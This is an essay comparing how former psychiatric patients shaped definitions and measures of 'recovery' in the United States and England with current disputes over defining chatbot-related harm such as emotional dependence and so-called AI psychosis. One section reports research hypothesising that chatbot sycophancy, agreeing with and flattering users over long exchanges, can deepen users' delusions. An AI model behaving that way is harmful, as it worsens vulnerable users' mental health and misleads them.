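# Does the psychiatric survivor movement's fight over defining recovery offer a precedent for defining psychological harm from AI?

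## What recovery, the survivor movement and chatbot-related harm mean

The consumer/survivor movement consists of people who use, or have been through, psychiatric services and who claim a say over them. Since the 1970s its members have disputed what professionals mean by "recovery" from mental illness, and part of their definition is now in government policy and in the measures that services use to judge results. A similar dispute has begun over chatbots. Companies, clinicians and legislators are deciding when attachment to a chatbot becomes dependence, and when long conversations with one have harmed someone's mind. The people whose experience they describe have had little formal part in those decisions.

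### Consumers, survivors and their objections

Former patients in the United States began to organize around 1970. *The Ex-Patients' Movement*, a 1990 history by the activist Judi Chamberlin, traces the first groups to Portland, Oregon, where the Insane Liberation Front formed in 1970, and then to New York, Boston and San Francisco. The groups had almost no money, and most members were poor. About fifty people attended the first conference, in Detroit in 1973. The psychology professor who co-sponsored it had proposed the title "The Rights of the Mentally Disabled", which the former patients rejected as stigmatizing. From 1976, only patients and ex-patients could attend. Chamberlin explains that groups that admitted outsiders soon dropped their more radical aims and ended up being led by their few non-patient members.

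In the movement's vocabulary, a consumer is someone who uses or has used mental health services (usually called a "service user" in Britain) and works for change with or inside the mental health system. A survivor regards psychiatric treatment itself as something they had to survive. According to the *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements* in the US Surgeon General's 1999 report on mental health, critics of the word "consumer" object that it suggests a power to choose among services that patients do not have. Chamberlin objected that the law still allowed others to commit and treat these "consumers" against their will, and that they still lived with "the defining of their experience by others".

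By 1985 the difference had produced two national organizations. The National Mental Health Consumers' Association wanted to improve the system, while the group later called the National Association of Psychiatric Survivors opposed all involuntary treatment. The Surgeon General's overview adds that the survivors' group rejected psychiatric drugs and hospitalization. The group's own statement of goals, which Chamberlin quotes, is milder. It supported free choice for people who wanted psychiatric services and gave informed consent. Both organizations eventually disbanded. Neither could speak for patients in general, because most patients and ex-patients had probably never heard of any of these groups, as Chamberlin conceded. The overview also found racial and ethnic minorities underrepresented in the movement.

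Forced treatment was the survivor movement's central grievance. Courts can order psychiatric treatment for an unwilling adult, which almost never happens with physical illness. In 1975 seven patients at Boston State Hospital brought a lawsuit that eventually established a limited right to refuse psychiatric drugs in Massachusetts. Other states followed, but Chamberlin thought this gained patients little, because most of those whose refusals reached a hearing still had to take the drugs.

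Former patients also found that people doubted them because of their diagnosis. Reporters disbelieved them or remarked on their mental state, and professionals complained that they were "disruptive" at meetings. One of the twenty members of the President's Commission on Mental Health, which reported in 1978, was an ex-patient, but that member had never worked with an ex-patient group. Discounting someone's testimony because of a diagnosis is an example of what philosophers call epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower. In response, ex-patient groups asserted the authority of lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of a condition, a treatment or a harm. They also insisted that a member's anger at the mental health system was a legitimate feeling, not a symptom.

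Many patients were also told that they would be ill for life. *People can fully recover from mental illness*, by the National Empowerment Center, a consumer/survivor organization, argues that calling an illness permanent shuts a person out of society for good, because others take the label as proof that the person cannot hold a job or raise a child. Professionals' own research gave the movement considerable support on this point. *Recovery in Serious Mental Illness*, by Davidson, O'Connell and colleagues, reports that long-term studies of schizophrenia, beginning in 1967, found partial to full recovery in 25 to 65 percent of each sample. Those studies defined recovery in the ordinary medical way, as fewer symptoms and a return to earlier health.

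### Two meanings of recovery

That medical sense is now called clinical recovery, which professionals judge by reduced symptoms and restored functioning. According to Slade and Longden (2015), in *Empirical evidence about recovery and mental health*, it is a state that a person is either in or not in, an observer can see it, a clinician rates it, and its definition is the same for everyone.

In 2005 a working group published a rule for one component of recovery, the remission of symptoms in schizophrenia. The rule can use the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, on which a clinician scores each symptom from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). It counts eight of the scale's thirty items, which the psychiatrist Henry Nasrallah lists in an editorial: delusions, disorganized thinking, hallucinations, unusual thought content, mannerisms and posturing, blunted emotion, social withdrawal, and lack of spontaneity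 in conversation. A patient is in remission when all eight scores have been 3 ("mild") or lower for at least six months. *Statistical validation of the criteria for symptom remission in schizophrenia* (Opler, Yang and colleagues, 2007) compared the rule with total symptom scores and other endpoints, using data on 675 people from a one-year clinical trial.

The working group deliberately left work and friendship out of the rule. It treated remission as a necessary step toward recovery, and thought researchers did not yet know enough to write criteria for recovery itself. A fuller clinical definition, which Slade and Longden describe as widely used, requires full remission of symptoms, at least part-time work or study, independent living without supervision by family or other informal carers, and friends to do things with, all sustained for two years.

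Personal recovery is recovery judged by the person, as a life they value whether or not symptoms remain. Its standard wording comes from a professional, William Anthony, who directed a psychiatric rehabilitation center at Boston University and drew on the published writings of consumers and survivors. In *Recovery from Mental Illness* (1993), he called recovery a "deeply personal, unique process" of changing one's attitudes, values, goals and roles, and "a way of living a satisfying, hopeful, and contributing life" even with the limitations that illness causes. He compared it to paraplegia, where the person can recover although the spinal cord has not. He also thought that people might have to recover from the treatment setting and from stigma, as well as from the illness, and that some would recover without professional help. Slade and Longden call Anthony's definition the most widely cited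 and say that it underpins most recovery policy internationally. A later US federal consensus statement has much in common with it.

An invented case shows how far the two meanings can differ. Ruth has a diagnosis of schizophrenia and still hears voices, but she has a part-time job, lives alone and sees friends every week. Under the 2005 rule, she is in remission if her clinician has rated the voices at 3, and her other seven scores no higher, for six months. If the clinician rates the voices at 4, she is not in remission, regardless of her job and friends. The fuller clinical definition does count her job and friends, but they cannot offset her symptoms, and someone who reads "full" remission strictly might say she falls short even at 3.

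Under Anthony's definition, Ruth decides whether she has recovered. She may say that she recovered years ago and that the voices are a nuisance she has learned to manage. But if the voices stopped and every score fell to 1, while she disliked her job and grieved for the years she spent in hospital, she might say that she had not recovered, although a clinician would say that she had. So personal recovery is not simply an easier standard to meet than clinical recovery.

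Some people with experience of mental illness dislike this division. *Recovery Constructs and the Continued Debate That Limits Consumer Recovery*, an essay by a consumer, objects to treating clinical recovery as an outcome and consumers' recovery as an endless process, because that brings back the hopelessness of "chronic" illness. The author had spent seven months in hospital. Her acute symptoms eased after two months, but her psychiatrist refused to discharge her because she seemed to have no relationship with anyone. She spent the other five months relearning how to live with her family and friends, which she later judged crucial, and did not use specialist services in the next four years. The National Empowerment Center disagrees with the rehabilitation tradition for a different reason. It holds that everybody can recover fully, and opposes any definition that presumes lasting illness.

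People who have experienced psychosis still agree on some of what recovery means. Slade and Longden cite a study that presented 381 of them with possible statements about recovery. The two that drew the widest agreement described it as achieving a personally acceptable quality of life and as feeling better about oneself. Slade and Longden admit that a subjective standard is inconvenient for governments, which have relied on experts to decide who receives support.

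### The chatbot harms in dispute

An affected user is a person whose chatbot use has changed their mental state or relationships, for better or worse. Four kinds of harm recur in the debate about these users, and none has a settled definition.

Emotional dependence is the broadest form of chatbot-related harm. In a survey that the American Psychological Association (APA) released in June 2026, 36 percent of psychologists said that their patients were developing some level of dependency on a chatbot. The survey does not measure how many patients are dependent, and each respondent had to decide what counted as dependency. Calling reliance "unhealthy" is a judgment that assumes some reliance is healthy and that somebody can tell the two apart. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term emotional reliance and treats attachment to a chatbot as a concern when it comes at the expense of relationships,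 well-being or obligations.

The distress users feel when a company withdraws a model is harder to classify. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o described its retirement as a bereavement. A clinician might take such grief as evidence of dependence. The user might answer that people grieve when they lose something they valued, and that the company caused the loss. Former psychiatric patients had much the same argument about their anger.

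AI-associated delusions, which the press calls "AI psychosis", are fixed false beliefs that arise or grow during long chatbot use. People have long had delusions about radio and television, but a chatbot, unlike a television, talks back, as the interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) points out. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize a mechanism with three parts: the chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces material tailored to that user, and shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Over a long exchange, these behaviors may develop a delusion further than the user would have alone.

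The evidence on these delusions is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical center in which cases seemed to be rare and 61 percent of them involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. The direction of causation is also unclear. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, it is equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to heavy chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. As far as their affiliations show, researchers with no diagnosis of their own have written most of this literature, though the affiliations in Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, include a Lived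 Experience Advisory Board at King's College London.

### What "defining" covers, and who takes part

People who say they want a part in defining recovery or harm may be asking for any of four things.

One way to define something is to choose the word for it. The former patients in Detroit did this when they refused the professor's title. Choosing between "AI psychosis", the press term, and "AI-associated delusions" is similar, because "AI psychosis" suggests that the AI is the cause and covers more symptoms than delusions.

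Another is to write the measure, which means deciding which questions go on the form. The consumer essay on recovery criticizes a standard outcome scale used in several countries for concentrating on symptoms and being unable to record what the essayist had regained as a mother and a wife. Measures matter beyond research because they often drive which services exist, as the essay notes.

Someone must also set the threshold, meaning the score or duration at which a case counts. Slade and Longden examine a review of fifty schizophrenia studies which concluded that about one person in seven recovers. The reviewers counted a recovery only if good outcomes lasted at least two years, and only four of the fifty studies had recruited from the general population. Recovery rates in the individual studies ranged from 0 to 58 percent. Slade and Longden argue that each of the reviewers' main choices made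 the result more pessimistic.

Finally, somebody decides what consequences a definition has. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme required claimants to have an impairment that was permanent or likely to be permanent. A claimant like Ruth, who regards herself as recovered but still needs support, could damage her claim by saying she has recovered. A definition of chatbot-related harm might lead to a changed reply, a withdrawn model or a legal duty on the company.

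Taking part also comes in degrees. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked these on eight rungs, using US federal programs for poor neighborhoods as examples:

| Rungs | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Receive "education" or "cure" |
| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | Hear, speak or advise, while officials decide |
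| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold a majority, or govern |

Consultation means surveys, neighborhood meetings and public hearings, after which officials may ignore what they heard. In Philadelphia, which Arnstein classed as partnership, residents held five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it. In New Haven, residents held eleven of twenty-one seats, which is delegated power. Under full control, residents would run the program and its policy themselves. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in one program shared significant power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

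The therapy rung is clearly relevant to psychiatry. Arnstein used it for cases in which experts treat powerlessness as mental illness and try to change the citizen instead of fixing the problem. In one case, a hospital doctor sent a father home with a seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. The father complained to a local agency, and its board invited him to attend child-care sessions.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said that real programs might need 150 rungs. It also ranks groups by their power, not by the results they get. In Denver, for example, planners only consulted residents, but they learned that local shops gave credit as well as overcharging, and the two sides agreed to replace a planned consumer-education program with new credit institutions. A group can also rank high on the ladder for one part of defining a term and low for another. Former patients might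 choose the word "recovery" while professionals still set the threshold.

Few published works directly compare the movement's fight over recovery with the current one over chatbots, so the comparison has to rest on separate cases from each. The question is whether what former patients won, and how they won it, gives affected users a usable precedent, and if so, for which of the four kinds of defining and on which rung.

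## How former patients shaped the United States definition of recovery

The first ex-patient groups campaigned for legal rights and for help that psychiatrists did not control, not over the word "recovery". Judi Chamberlin set out the second demand in *On Our Own: Patient-Controlled Alternatives to the Mental Health System* (1978). The groups were small, scattered and voluntary, and kept in touch mostly through a newsletter and a yearly conference. Chamberlin's book reached general readers, and many consumers first joined an organization after reading it. According to NCMHR, a coalition of consumer/survivor organizations, she received a presidential award in 1992 and wrote a report for the National Council on Disability in 2000.

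### First-person accounts and their professional readers

Professional writing on mental health seldom mentioned recovery before the late 1980s, although consumers had been writing about it for decades, as Onken, Dumont and colleagues (2002) point out in *Mental Health Recovery*. Patricia Deegan, a psychologist with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, wrote one of the accounts that professionals took up. In a 1988 article she described people recovering "a new sense of self and of purpose" within the limits of their disability and beyond them. In 1992 she added that the real problems were barriers in their surroundings that kept people from living, working and learning where they chose. Perkins and Repper (2021) quote both articles in an *Editorial* on whether to keep the word "recovery".

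Priscilla Ridgway, then a researcher at the University of Kansas, compared Deegan's account with three others from the 1980s and listed eight shared themes, none of which was the disappearance of symptoms. The themes included regaining hope after despair, coping actively instead of adjusting passively, and no longer seeing oneself mainly as a mental patient.

The long-term studies in which many people with schizophrenia had recovered made it harder for skeptical psychiatrists to dismiss a personal account by saying that the writer was an exception or had never had the illness. Some psychiatrists already doubted that schizophrenia was incurable, and they supported consumers who wrote about their own lives. According to *The principles of recovery-oriented mental health services*, a review of national guidelines, respected journals such as *Schizophrenia Bulletin* later published many of these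 accounts. William Anthony drew on them for his 1993 definition of personal recovery, which he proposed as the guiding vision for the whole mental health system. His article appeared in the same rehabilitation journal as Deegan's.

### What 115 consumers said helped and hindered them

By the end of the 1990s, many states said they had adopted the idea of recovery. In a 1999 survey, two-thirds of the 49 states and territories that replied said their consumer surveys covered it. Most of these used questions from a general report card on services that was not designed to measure recovery. Other researchers found that some states had simply renamed their existing programs "recovery-oriented".

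Several state mental health agencies wanted a better measure, so they brought officials, researchers and consumers together in Austin, Texas, in May 2000. The group refused to write a standardized measure of individual recovery. Its members feared that officials would eventually use one to cut people off from public services. They also thought that recovery differed too much from person to person to be a standard state, and that no existing scale had been tested adequately, so they decided to measure services instead.

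The difference matters to someone like Ruth, who hears voices but has a job and friends. An individual measure would give Ruth a score, and if it were high, an official might decide that she no longer needs help. A measure of services would rate how much easier or harder the people and programs around Ruth make her life. A good result would be treated as evidence that the services work, and Ruth would keep her support.

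The Austin group drafted a definition of recovery and a list of possible indicators, but it was dissatisfied with its own brainstorming and wanted to hear from consumers outside the usual circle of leaders. A research team of five therefore organized ten focus groups in nine states between February and April 2001. State agencies recruited and paid the participants. Often the state's director of consumer affairs or its consumer organization found people through existing networks. New York sent flyers to every peer-run and community support program in two areas, then chose as varied a group as possible from the applicants. Each session lasted about five hours and had at least one consumer as a facilitator.

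The facilitators first asked about five parts of life: resources, choices, independence, connections with other people, and hope. For each one, they asked what helped and what got in the way. They asked about mental health staff and services only afterward, so that people could first name anything that mattered to them. Finally, they asked for advice to the state's decision makers. The sessions produced more than 1,000 pages of transcript, which the researchers sorted into themes. State staff then mailed the participants a summary and telephoned to ask whether the themes reflected what their group had said.

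Many of the things people wanted, including a livable income, safe housing, transportation and a telephone, had little to do with psychiatry. One participant in Colorado paid $360 a year to the person appointed to manage their benefits, money that could have gone toward shoes and clothing. Many feared that taking a job would cost them their medical coverage. Participants said hope came from friends, from other consumers who had done well, and from staff who expected them to improve. Every group wanted more services run by consumers.

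Participants complained about services more than about anything else. They described coercion, long and involuntary hospital stays, pessimistic staff, and rules that let people get help only after they had deteriorated. "The system is a gatekeeper more than a caretaker," said one person in New York. Participants disagreed about medication more than the survivor movement's politics might suggest. One lost hope after being told the drugs would be for life, while others thought that people who stopped taking their medication made less progress.

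These 115 people were not typical patients. At least 75 percent had belonged to a consumer/survivor organization, whereas Chamberlin believed most patients had never heard of one. At least half had finished college or a technical program, and 69 percent were white. Only 15 reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia, although most of the argument about prognosis concerned that illness. Of those with a diagnosis, 80 agreed with it and 11 did not. Onken and colleagues acknowledge that participants selected themselves, and that focus groups cannot show which themes matter most.

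The staff who telephoned participants also asked them to choose, for each set of questions, the three themes that most deserved attention. The researchers planned to use these choices in drafting the indicators. The resulting Recovery Oriented System Indicators (ROSI) combine a survey of service users with a profile of administrative data. Consumers influenced the measure at several points, and at least one of the five researchers, Ruth Ralph, was a consumer herself. But the research team had chosen the five areas of life before the focus groups met, building on a longer list from Austin, and it decided how to group the answers.

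### The 2004 conference and the 2006 definition

The federal government took up the definition of recovery in 2004. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the agency that funds and promotes mental health services, held a conference on 16 and 17 December with a committee on disability research and six other federal agencies. According to SAMHSA's *National Consensus Statement on Mental Health Recovery*, more than 110 expert panelists took part, including consumers, family members, providers, advocates, researchers, academics, state and local officials, and representatives of managed care companies and accreditation bodies.

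SAMHSA's accounts of the 2004 conference do not give the number of consumers, and the statement does not mention a vote, so it is hard to judge how much power consumers had. Arnstein could place Philadelphia's program on the ladder partly by counting the residents' seats. Federal agencies called the 2004 meeting, and SAMHSA issued the text, which it described as derived from the panelists' deliberations. On that evidence, consumers were advisers, somewhere on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder, although a large, organized group could have had more influence than the format suggests.

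The consensus statement on mental health recovery became public in early 2006. SAMHSA News' *Consensus Statement Defines Mental Health Recovery* (2006) reported that the statement defined recovery as "a journey of healing and transformation" through which someone with mental health problems becomes able to lead a meaningful life in a community they have chosen, while trying to fulfill their potential.

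Some of those words are older than the conference. In 1999, after studying first-person accounts and research by consumers, Ridgway called recovery "an on-going journey of healing and transformation". The Austin group discussed her wording in 2000. She then helped to write *An Analysis of the Definitions and Elements of Recovery* (Onken, Craig and colleagues, 2004), a background paper for the federal conference. According to its author notes, Ralph was a consumer researcher, and Ridgway had personal experience of recovery after a brain trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. SAMHSA does not say who proposed the phrase at the conference, but the close match suggests that it came from Ridgway's definition, and so indirectly from the accounts she had studied.

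Ten components follow the definition: self-direction, individualized and person-centered, empowerment, holistic, non-linear, strengths-based, peer support, respect, responsibility, and hope. On paper, several of them give consumers considerable control. Under self-direction, individuals must by definition direct their own recovery, and they set their own goals. Under empowerment, consumers have the authority to take part in all decisions that affect their lives, including how resources are allocated. Every focus group had asked for peer support.

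Other points that the focus groups raised are missing from the federal definition or weaker in it. Housing and employment appear in a list under "holistic", but none of the components mentions poverty or coercion. The definition drafted in Austin described recovery as an interaction between a person and the environment. The federal definition describes it as one person's journey, although the components add that services and society play crucial parts.

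The clinical meaning of recovery also persisted. On a web page about the conference, SAMHSA explained that for people who cannot be fully relieved of their symptoms, recovery "can entail" a process of reaching their highest level of functioning. This makes personal recovery a second best for people who cannot recover clinically, whereas Deegan and Anthony had offered it as a standard in its own right.

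### The later definition that added substance use

In 2005, SAMHSA had written a separate definition of recovery from addiction, which required abstinence. Many people have both an addiction and a mental illness, so in August 2010 the agency brought representatives of the two groups together to draft a common definition. This time it also invited public comment. *Realizing Recovery* (del Vecchio, Nugent and colleagues, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 people took part, submitting nearly 500 ideas, over 1,200 comments on them and more than 8,500 supporting votes. SAMHSA weighed the comments, wrote the definition itself, posted it in December 2011 and revised it slightly in March 2012.

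The resulting definition describes recovery from mental disorders, substance use disorders or both as "a process of change" in which people become healthier, direct their own lives and try to fulfill their potential. SAMHSA added four things that support such a life: health, home, purpose and community. Income now appears under purpose, and one of the ten new principles concerns trauma, which services had overlooked, according to the 2002 focus-group report. The text also sets abstinence as the goal for people with addictions, although under another principle individuals define their own goals.

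Davidson, Rowe and colleagues (2021) object in *Recovery-Oriented Systems of Care* that this version never mentions what the person is recovering from. They suspect that advocates who disliked the word "disorder" pressed for the omission. They also argue that a definition that applies to everyone does not give anyone a particular claim to publicly funded support. The heading of SAMHSA's text does name mental and substance use disorders, so only the sentence below it omits them. Their concern about funding is stronger, because SAMHSA wanted the definition to help people "design, measure, and reimburse" services. If recovery just means reaching one's full potential, an insurer can reasonably question why it should pay for those services.

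### How former patients got a hearing

The presidential commission that reported in 1978 included one ex-patient, but in 2004 SAMHSA listed consumers first among its panelists. Federal money explains part of the change, because it helped build a national body of consumer leaders. In the early 1980s the National Institute of Mental Health began paying for technical help to peer-support groups. This led in 1985 to the first Alternatives Conference, a national training event for consumer leaders that later drew 1,400 people in some years. The ex-patient movement's own conference, which was closed to professionals, met for the last time in 1985.

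Congress then made some participation compulsory. A 1986 law set up a system to investigate abuse and neglect in psychiatric facilities and required the programs it funded to include consumers on their advisory bodies. States also had to set up planning councils that included consumers before they could receive their annual federal grants. SAMHSA hired its first openly identified consumer in 1995. This chronology comes from del Vecchio and colleagues, who all worked for the agency and present its history favorably, but the laws and meetings they list are public record.

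Officials had their own reasons to listen. In 2003 a presidential commission called for a system in which everyone who used services could expect to recover, and in its plan for carrying this out, the government named recovery as the "single most important goal". SAMHSA then had to define the word. States wanted indicators, and research allies such as the Onken team could turn what consumers said into a form state agencies could use.

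Recovery programs could also save money. In Psychiatric News' *Recovery Movement Gains Influence In Mental Health Programs*, Stephen Holsenbeck, a psychiatrist at a managed care company, described a "convergence" between managed care and the recovery movement. One of the company's sites had replaced group residences and day treatment with rehabilitation and peer support, which saved money and, Holsenbeck said, improved how consumers functioned. Such allies made the idea of recovery easier to adopt, but they also had an interest in concluding that people needed fewer services, which was close to what the Austin group had feared.

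The psychiatrists who would have to use the new definition had less say in the policy. *Barriers to Recovery and Recommendations for Change*, a report on a Pennsylvania conference, notes that recovery had spread through public policy without anyone exploring how community psychiatrists saw it. The three psychiatrists Psychiatric News interviewed, including Holsenbeck, were sympathetic. One of them, Robert Rosenheck, warned that authorities can use science to control how other people's lives are defined.

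### What the definition left in place

SAMHSA's statement did not override state laws on involuntary treatment. A court could still order a patient to take medication, and the patient's recovery was then hardly self-directed in the sense of the statement's first component. Focus group participants had complained of coercion, and Onken and colleagues had concluded that moving away from it would require alternative services and staff training. SAMHSA did not specify in its statement when, if ever, coercion is compatible with recovery, which was the main issue for survivors who opposed all forced treatment.

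Professionals who adopted the idea of recovery also kept diagnosis, which early activists had attacked as unnecessary labeling, according to *Two Birds, One Stone*, an article by a group of mental health professionals. They softened the language instead, for example by speaking of "a person with schizophrenia". The article attributes this to professionals' place in the established system, which they can change only within its financial and legal rules.

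Those payment rules did change a little. In 2007 the federal Medicaid program, which pays for much of the care of poor and disabled people, told states how to bill for services that peers provide. By 2012 almost every state had brought peer workers into its mental health and addiction services or was preparing to. Consumers had asked for peer services, so this was a real gain. Funding for other services still depended largely on medical necessity, meaning that a person had to be ill enough to need them. Davidson and colleagues describe people who were refused care because, being "in recovery", they seemed too well for it, and others who were told that they needed a different kind of service, which received less money.

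In the United States, consumers had their greatest influence over what "recovery" meant, and they played a substantial part in developing one measure of services. They had much less influence over the consequences, since courts still decided on forced treatment, clinicians made the diagnoses, and insurers and public programs decided what to pay for.

### Did professionals drive the idea?

In 2002 Mary O'Hagan, a leader of the service user movement in New Zealand, wrote that service users there had argued in the late 1990s over whether to adopt the word "recovery" at all. Some objected that it implied an illness they did not believe they had. Others objected that it meant going back to an earlier self, when the experience had changed them. They "nearly didn't adopt" it, O'Hagan wrote, and would gladly have chosen another word if they could have agreed on one. O'Hagan also reported three deeper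 concerns about the American idea of recovery: that it was imported, that it treated recovery as an individual process and overlooked the social one, and that professionals in psychiatric rehabilitation had perhaps done more to drive it than service users had.

The history partly supports this. Anthony, who wrote the definition that most policies are based on, ran a rehabilitation center. Deegan published in a rehabilitation journal. State agencies started the study that led to ROSI, and federal agencies convened the conference. The complaint about individualism also applies to the federal text, because the environment, which was prominent in the Austin definition, had disappeared from the main sentence by 2006.

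Perkins and Repper reply that the idea of recovery came from people with first-hand experience, and that services later took it over and turned it into something they do to patients. Deegan had written about barriers in the environment as early as 1992, so the idea had a social side from near the start. Perkins and Repper think that giving up the word "recovery" would mean giving up the experience it was founded on, and they would rather reclaim it. O'Hagan similarly concluded that the movement had been right to use the word, provided that it defined the word clearly and that ownership passed to the people concerned.

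The publication dates support this reply, since Deegan's article came out five years before Anthony's, and Anthony built on accounts like hers. But professionals and users were less sharply divided in the United States than the dispute implies. Deegan was a psychologist, Ralph a researcher, and Ridgway had been through recovery herself. People with both professional standing and personal experience brought the idea from memoirs into focus groups and then toward a federal text. Most of the 115 people in the focus groups lacked that professional standing, and their complaints about poverty and coercion were weakened the most in the process.

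## User-built measures and the backlash against recovery in England

Around 2001, the British government and England's organized service users both wanted recovery to guide mental health services. Over the following years, researchers turned personal recovery into a questionnaire score, and critics accused policymakers of using the idea to take support away. By 2018, some service users had organized against the word "recovery".

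In *On Our Own Terms*, Wallcraft, Read and Sweeney (2003) recorded what the movement wanted. The research was user-led, meaning that people who had used mental health services designed it and carried it out. They surveyed mental health user groups across England, received 318 replies and then looked closely at 25 groups. Members broadly agreed that they wanted services "oriented towards recovery, employment and social inclusion" and opposed any extension of compulsory treatment.

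The government adopted recovery as policy while extending compulsion over psychiatric patients. In 2001 the Department of Health published *The Journey to Recovery*, a summary of its plans for mental health. McWade (2016), in *Recovery-as-Policy as a Form of Neoliberal State Making*, points out that the summary blamed past neglect on old asylums, lack of money and public prejudice, and left out psychiatric practice and the patients who had campaigned against it. In 2008 England introduced community treatment orders, which impose conditions on some patients after they leave hospital. Slade, Amering and colleagues (2014), in *Uses and abuses of recovery*, report that clinicians made 4,220 of these orders in 2011/12. The orders were supposed to reduce compulsory admissions, but admissions rose from 44,093 in 2007/08 to 48,631 in 2011/12.

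### How patients wrote a ward questionnaire

Health researchers call a questionnaire "patient-reported" if patients fill it in. Diana Rose, who has used mental health services and studies them at King's College London, objects that clinicians and researchers usually still choose the questions. In *Participatory research*, Rose (2018) describes a method in which service users also write the questions. One questionnaire developed this way is VOICE (Views on Inpatient Care), which measures what patients think of an acute psychiatric ward.

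The VOICE team first drew up a list of topics from published research, a pilot and the advice of a reference group made up mostly of former inpatients. Then 37 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in four London boroughs within the previous two years helped to create the measure (Evans, Rose and colleagues, *VOICE*, 2012).

They met in four focus groups, away from hospital premises. A leaflet for participants, Service User Research Enterprise's *VOICE* (2009), names the facilitators as Jo Evans and Diana Rose, both service user researchers. They told the groups that they had used mental health services themselves, and one of them had been an involuntary inpatient. The team paid participants, although welfare rules limited how much. It had planned to reserve one group for people who had been detained, but every group included some.

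Each group met twice. After the first meeting, the researchers sorted the transcript into themes, and at the second they asked whether they had understood correctly. Participants mostly agreed and added things they had forgotten to mention. From both sets of transcripts the researchers wrote 34 short statements, such as "Staff give me medication instead of talking to me". Patients rate each on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Removing duplicates and less relevant items left 22.

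Two expert panels of service users, fifteen people in all, reviewed the draft. One was made up of volunteers from the focus groups, who checked that it still reflected what they had said, and the other of recent inpatients who had not seen it before. Both could change the items, the language and the layout. The researchers then tried the questionnaire on current inpatients in batches of ten, fixing ambiguities after each batch until none remained. They also dropped one more duplicate item.

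The team then began psychometric testing, which checks whether a questionnaire gives consistent and stable scores. They removed two items because the answers to them did not fit with the rest. The remaining 19 items scored 0.92 for internal consistency, where 1 is the maximum. Forty inpatients completed VOICE twice, six to ten days apart, and the agreement between their two scores was 0.88. Most of these inpatients had a diagnosis of active psychosis, despite a textbook claim, mentioned by Rose, that such testing works only with people who are "cognitively intact".

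The order of these steps affects who decides what the measure covers. In conventional scale-building, as Rose describes it, researchers pick questions from older scales and the literature, guided by statistics. In VOICE, statistics could be used to drop a question that patients had written, but were not used to add any.

### Did the patients' questions work better?

VOICE covers different topics from the Service Satisfaction Scale, the conventional questionnaire that the team used for comparison. That scale's 33 items include office procedures, the appearance of the grounds and ease of parking, all of which VOICE omits. VOICE has items on whether patients feel safe, whether staff respond well when the panic alarm goes off, whether patients can practice their religion, and whether staff respect their ethnic background.

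*Experience of Inpatient Mental Health Care* (Bakolis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared the two questionnaires using data from a trial on 16 wards. Staff received training in running therapeutic activities, two wards at a time and in random order, so that wards still waiting could serve as a comparison. The 1,058 patients in the analysis each answered once, either before their ward's training or up to two years after it.

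Patients rated their care 0.29 standard deviations better on VOICE after the training (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.54). The conventional scale showed an improvement of 0.24, but its confidence interval included zero. Bakolis and colleagues conclude that VOICE captured patients' perceptions better. This conclusion is generous, because the two estimates are nearly the same, and a result that just reaches statistical significance may not differ meaningfully from one that just misses it. The improvement on VOICE was concentrated among involuntary patients, at 0.48 compared with 0.01 for voluntary patients. One part of the conventional scale also showed an improvement among involuntary patients.

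The better argument for measures like VOICE is that a measure built without people who have lived experience may record the clinician's idea of the problem instead of the person's. *Including people with lived experience*, an account of developing a scale for people with psychosis, makes this point and also treats excluding them as a form of epistemic injustice, since it keeps them from adding to what society understands about their experience.

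Rose acknowledges that VOICE missed people who had probably experienced the most coercion. Nurses and social workers controlled access to potential participants and routinely held back those they thought too vulnerable or chaotic. Rose also notes that both researchers were white, although Black people are heavily overrepresented on such wards. When the team presented VOICE to a local user group, most members liked it, but one called it "simplistic" and another said they would have been too unwell to complete it.

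So service users had almost full control over the questions, though professionals influenced who could help write them. Service users had no power over what a hospital did with the answers. During one focus group, participants described treatment on a particular ward that Rose considered close to abuse. With the participants' permission, the researchers told the hospital trust's chief executive, and conditions seemed to improve, at least for a time. This depended on the researchers already knowing the chief executive and involved no questionnaire score.

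### Scoring a person's recovery

Unlike VOICE, which rates a ward, the Questionnaire about the Process of Recovery (QPR) rates a person, something the group that met in Austin had refused to do. As late as 2015, the QPR was the only recovery measure developed in England, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Questionnaire about the Process of Recovery (QPR)*.

Service users also had a large part in making the QPR. In *The questionnaire about the process of recovery (QPR)*, Neil, Pitt and colleagues (2009) took the items from in-depth interviews about recovery, and recruited 126 people with experience of psychosis through the National Health Service (NHS) and self-help organizations. They used statistical analysis to reduce the items from 25 to 22. Their guidelines, *The Process of Recovery Questionnaire (the QPR)*, credit a steering committee of local service users as collaborators.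 People rate items such as "I can actively engage with life" from 0 (disagree strongly) to 4 (agree strongly).

The 22 items formed two subscales: 17 "intrapersonal" items, about the person's own state, and 5 "interpersonal" items. When the developers later analyzed new data, they found that 15 items measured a single factor. All 15 were intrapersonal, so the shorter version dropped the interpersonal subscale.

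Researchers in England also produced CHIME, a general framework for personal recovery whose name stands for connectedness, hope and optimism, identity, meaning and purpose, and empowerment. *The PULSAR Specialist Care protocol*, a plan for a later Australian trial, explains that the framework came from a systematic review and synthesis of the literature on recovery. Its developers therefore had to work with what others had chosen to publish and, unlike the developers of the QPR, could not ask interviewees what they meant.

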